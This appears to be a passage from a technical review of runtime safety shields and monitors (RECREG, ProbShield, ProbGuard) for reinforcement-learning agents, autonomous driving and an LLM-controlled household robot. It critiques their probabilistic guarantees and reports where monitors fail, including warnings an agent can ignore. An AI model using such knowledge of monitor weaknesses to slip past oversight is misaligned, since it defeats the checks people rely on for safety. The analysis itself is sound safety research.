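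The stated guarantee also weakens as the run gets longer, because it holds with probability at least 1 − Σδₜ, where δₜ = 2δ at every step. With δ = 0.01, the sum reaches 1 after 50 steps and the lower bound falls to zero. Over an unbounded run, the sum is infinite for any positive δ, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Part of this problem is easy to fix. If the estimated model stays fixed, it is either accurate enough for the whole run or not, so its δ needs counting only once. If the program estimates risks by simulation, it can store one result for each product pair and action and divide the permitted failure probability among them.

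A second obstacle for unbounded runs is that no fixed amount of data is enough. The permitted error ε′ must be smaller than every εₜ, and the εₜ must shrink towards 0 for their sum to be finite.

The experiments did not meet these conditions. With the listed settings of ε′ = 0.0005 and δₜ = 0.0001, the paper's formula requires about 79 million simulated paths per check, but the program used 8,124. The results therefore show how the method performs without its guarantee.

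### RECREG and ProbShield compared

Goodall and Belardinelli compared ProbShield with the exact mode of RECREG in four environments, averaging over ten random seeds.

| Environment | Required safety | RECREG: safety | ProbShield: safety | RECREG: return | ProbShield: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | 0.990 | −21.4 | −26.0 |
| Bridge Crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
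| Colour Bomb | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 26.3 | 19.0 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.966 |

RECREG earned more in all four tasks, but in Media Streaming its safety probability was 0.951, below the required 0.96. In that task, the agent must keep a data buffer from running empty for 40 steps and pays a penalty of 1 each time it loads data quickly. The shortfall is one standard error, so it could be chance. The budget rule could also explain it, because a buffer usually drains over several steps before it is empty. ProbShield also fell short in Colour Bomb, by about one standard error. Since the transition probabilities are known, a model checker could have settled both cases by computing the risk of the final policies.

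The returns in the table are hard to compare because the two methods used different risk limits and learning algorithms. The listed settings give ProbShield a risk limit of 0.01 throughout, while RECREG was allowed 0.04 in Media Streaming and 0.05 in Bridge Crossing. A stricter limit would by itself lower the return. Of the four rules tested, only the one in Colour Bomb depends on history, and its automaton has 22 states. The other three are simple invariants.

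When RECREG had to learn the risks, its results were more mixed. In Mini Pacman, which has 8,124 states, the model-free mode reached a safety probability of 0.894 against the required 0.99. The model-based mode reached 0.984 but earned only 0.063, compared with 0.912 for the model-free mode. In the submarine game, with the rule about surfacing within 30 steps, the image-based version had a violation rate of 0.00025, compared with 0.0018 for an unconstrained learner, and a slightly higher average return. The risk limit in that game was a constant 0.01 per step in episodes of up to 27,000 steps, so the theorem on total risk does not apply.

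### ProbGuard: predicting what the agent will do

A shield built on a product MDP requires a model of what each action can lead to. ProbGuard, the monitor by Wang and colleagues, models only how the agent usually behaves. It turns each recorded run into a sequence of abstract states, which record whether conditions such as "stove on" and "agent in kitchen" are true, and builds a Markov chain from the transition frequencies. For driving rules with a deadline, it forms the product of this chain and the countdown automaton. During a run, it computes the probability of staying safe from the current state and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold θ.

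This probability differs from the minimum risk because it depends on how the robot usually behaves. Suppose the robot always takes "short" in the hall and "back" in the dirty room. In (hall, q1) its minimum risk is 0, because it could still wash, but a chain learned from its runs predicts a violation with probability 1. ProbGuard would therefore warn as soon as the robot entered the dirty room, two steps before the earliest possible violation. The chain contains no choices, so the prediction does not show that the robot could avoid the violation by taking "long". Once warnings change the robot's behaviour, the chain no longer describes it accurately.

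The driving tests used Apollo, an autonomous driving system, in simulation. The table gives the average warning time in seconds before a violation in seven scenarios, and the share of safe runs in which the monitor raised a false alarm.

| Rule | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop for a red light, scenario 1 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
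| Stop for a red light, scenario 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Stop for a red light, scenario 3 | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| No collision, scenario 1 | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| No collision, scenario 2 | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| *False alarms* | *0%* | *75%* | *100%* |

The monitor gave a warning before every violation, but at θ = 0.3, three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead. One came 0.01 seconds ahead, which is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds the monitor needs per check. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold where every safe run also triggers an alarm, and an alarm at the start of every run would give at least as much warning. Wang and colleagues report longer warnings than those from an earlier monitor, REDriver, in most scenarios, but they give no false-alarm rates for REDriver.

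Each driving model came from 30 recorded runs, but the formal guarantee requires 185 to 1,016 runs for an estimate within 0.1 of the true probability at 95% confidence. A stronger guarantee, which covers transitions absent from the data, is not achievable for driving because the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 30 runs do not certify the models and say they wanted to test whether the warnings are useful anyway. If the future depends on a fact the abstract state leaves out, the chain's predictions can be wrong however many runs are recorded.

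### What false alarms and missed violations cost

The household tests show both drawbacks. The agent was GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, controlling a simulated robot. ProbGuard either halted the agent or added a warning to its prompt and let it reconsider.

| Intervention | Unsafe outcomes | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
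| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Warnings reduced unsafe outcomes by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Halting at the same threshold reduced unsafe outcomes by 93.60% but kept only 17.5% of it. The warning is only text, so the agent can ignore it and act anyway.

The best setting depends on how bad an unsafe outcome is compared with an unfinished task. Going from no monitor to warnings prevents 26.56 unsafe outcomes per 100 tasks and loses 11.64 completed ones, which is worthwhile if one unsafe outcome is worse than losing 0.44 completed tasks. Going from warnings to halting at θ = 0.7 is worthwhile only if one unsafe outcome is worse than losing about 3.1 completed tasks. For halting at θ = 0.9, the threshold is 3.8. Burnt food may fall below these thresholds,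 but a house fire is far above them. Halting at θ = 0.5 is never the best choice, because warnings give fewer unsafe outcomes and more completed tasks.

The balance also depends on how often violations occur. If one drive in a thousand would end in a violation, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 75% raises about 749 false alarms for each real one, and a driver will soon ignore it. The false-alarm rate of 0% at θ = 0.3 comes from safe runs in six scenarios. If there was one run per scenario, the true rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

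If the shield unnecessarily blocks "short" in (hall, q0), the robot has to take "long", which takes two steps instead of one. This delay is minor compared with a violation. But a false alarm can be dangerous if the replacement action is riskier. If a faulty model overstates the risk of "back", the shield may send the robot out of the dirty room by "rush", which has a real risk of 0.2. Halting can also be dangerous. A household agent that stops while it is out of the kitchen and the stove is on will break the ten-minute rule, so the shield has to compute the risk of stopping as it does for any other action.
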